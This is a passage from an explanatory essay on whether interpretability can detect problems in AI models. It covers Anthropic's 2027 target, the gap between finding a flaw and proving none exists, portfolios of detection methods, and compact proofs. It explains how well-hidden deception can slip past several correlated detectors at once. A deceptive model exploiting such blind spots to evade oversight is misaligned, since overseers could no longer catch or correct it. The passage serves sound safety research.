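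Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a much higher target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to a medical scanner and bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic had already found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the company had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's.

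The deadline for Anthropic's target is close, and the evidence here doesn't show that the company can meet it. Success would also be hard to verify, because nobody has a complete list of any model's problems, and deliberately planted problems may be easier to find than accidental ones. Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

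### Detecting a problem and guaranteeing its absence

Researchers need only one convincing example to show that a model has a problem, and they can find it with a partial account of the model. Failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the method may have missed it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda favours using several methods that each add some confidence, including probes, which he considers simple and effective.

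The value of a portfolio of methods depends on how often they miss the same models. Suppose three methods each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same models because the deception is well hidden, 20% still get past, the same as with one method. Researchers can estimate this overlap for known problems but not for kinds of deception that nobody has seen.

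A guarantee has to cover every relevant input and account for every part of the model that could matter. Compact proofs show that this is possible for small networks, and that people don't have to understand every part as long as the proof allows for the worst that the remaining parts could do. AI systems could perhaps search for such proofs, and nobody would have to trust those systems, because a simple program can check a finished proof.

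Even then, an average guarantee may be too weak. A proof of 95.31% accuracy on the largest-number task allows mistakes on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs to find only one. The task also has an exact definition, so Gross and colleagues knew what they had to prove. Proving that a model is honest would require an equally exact definition of honesty, which even a complete circuit diagram would not provide.
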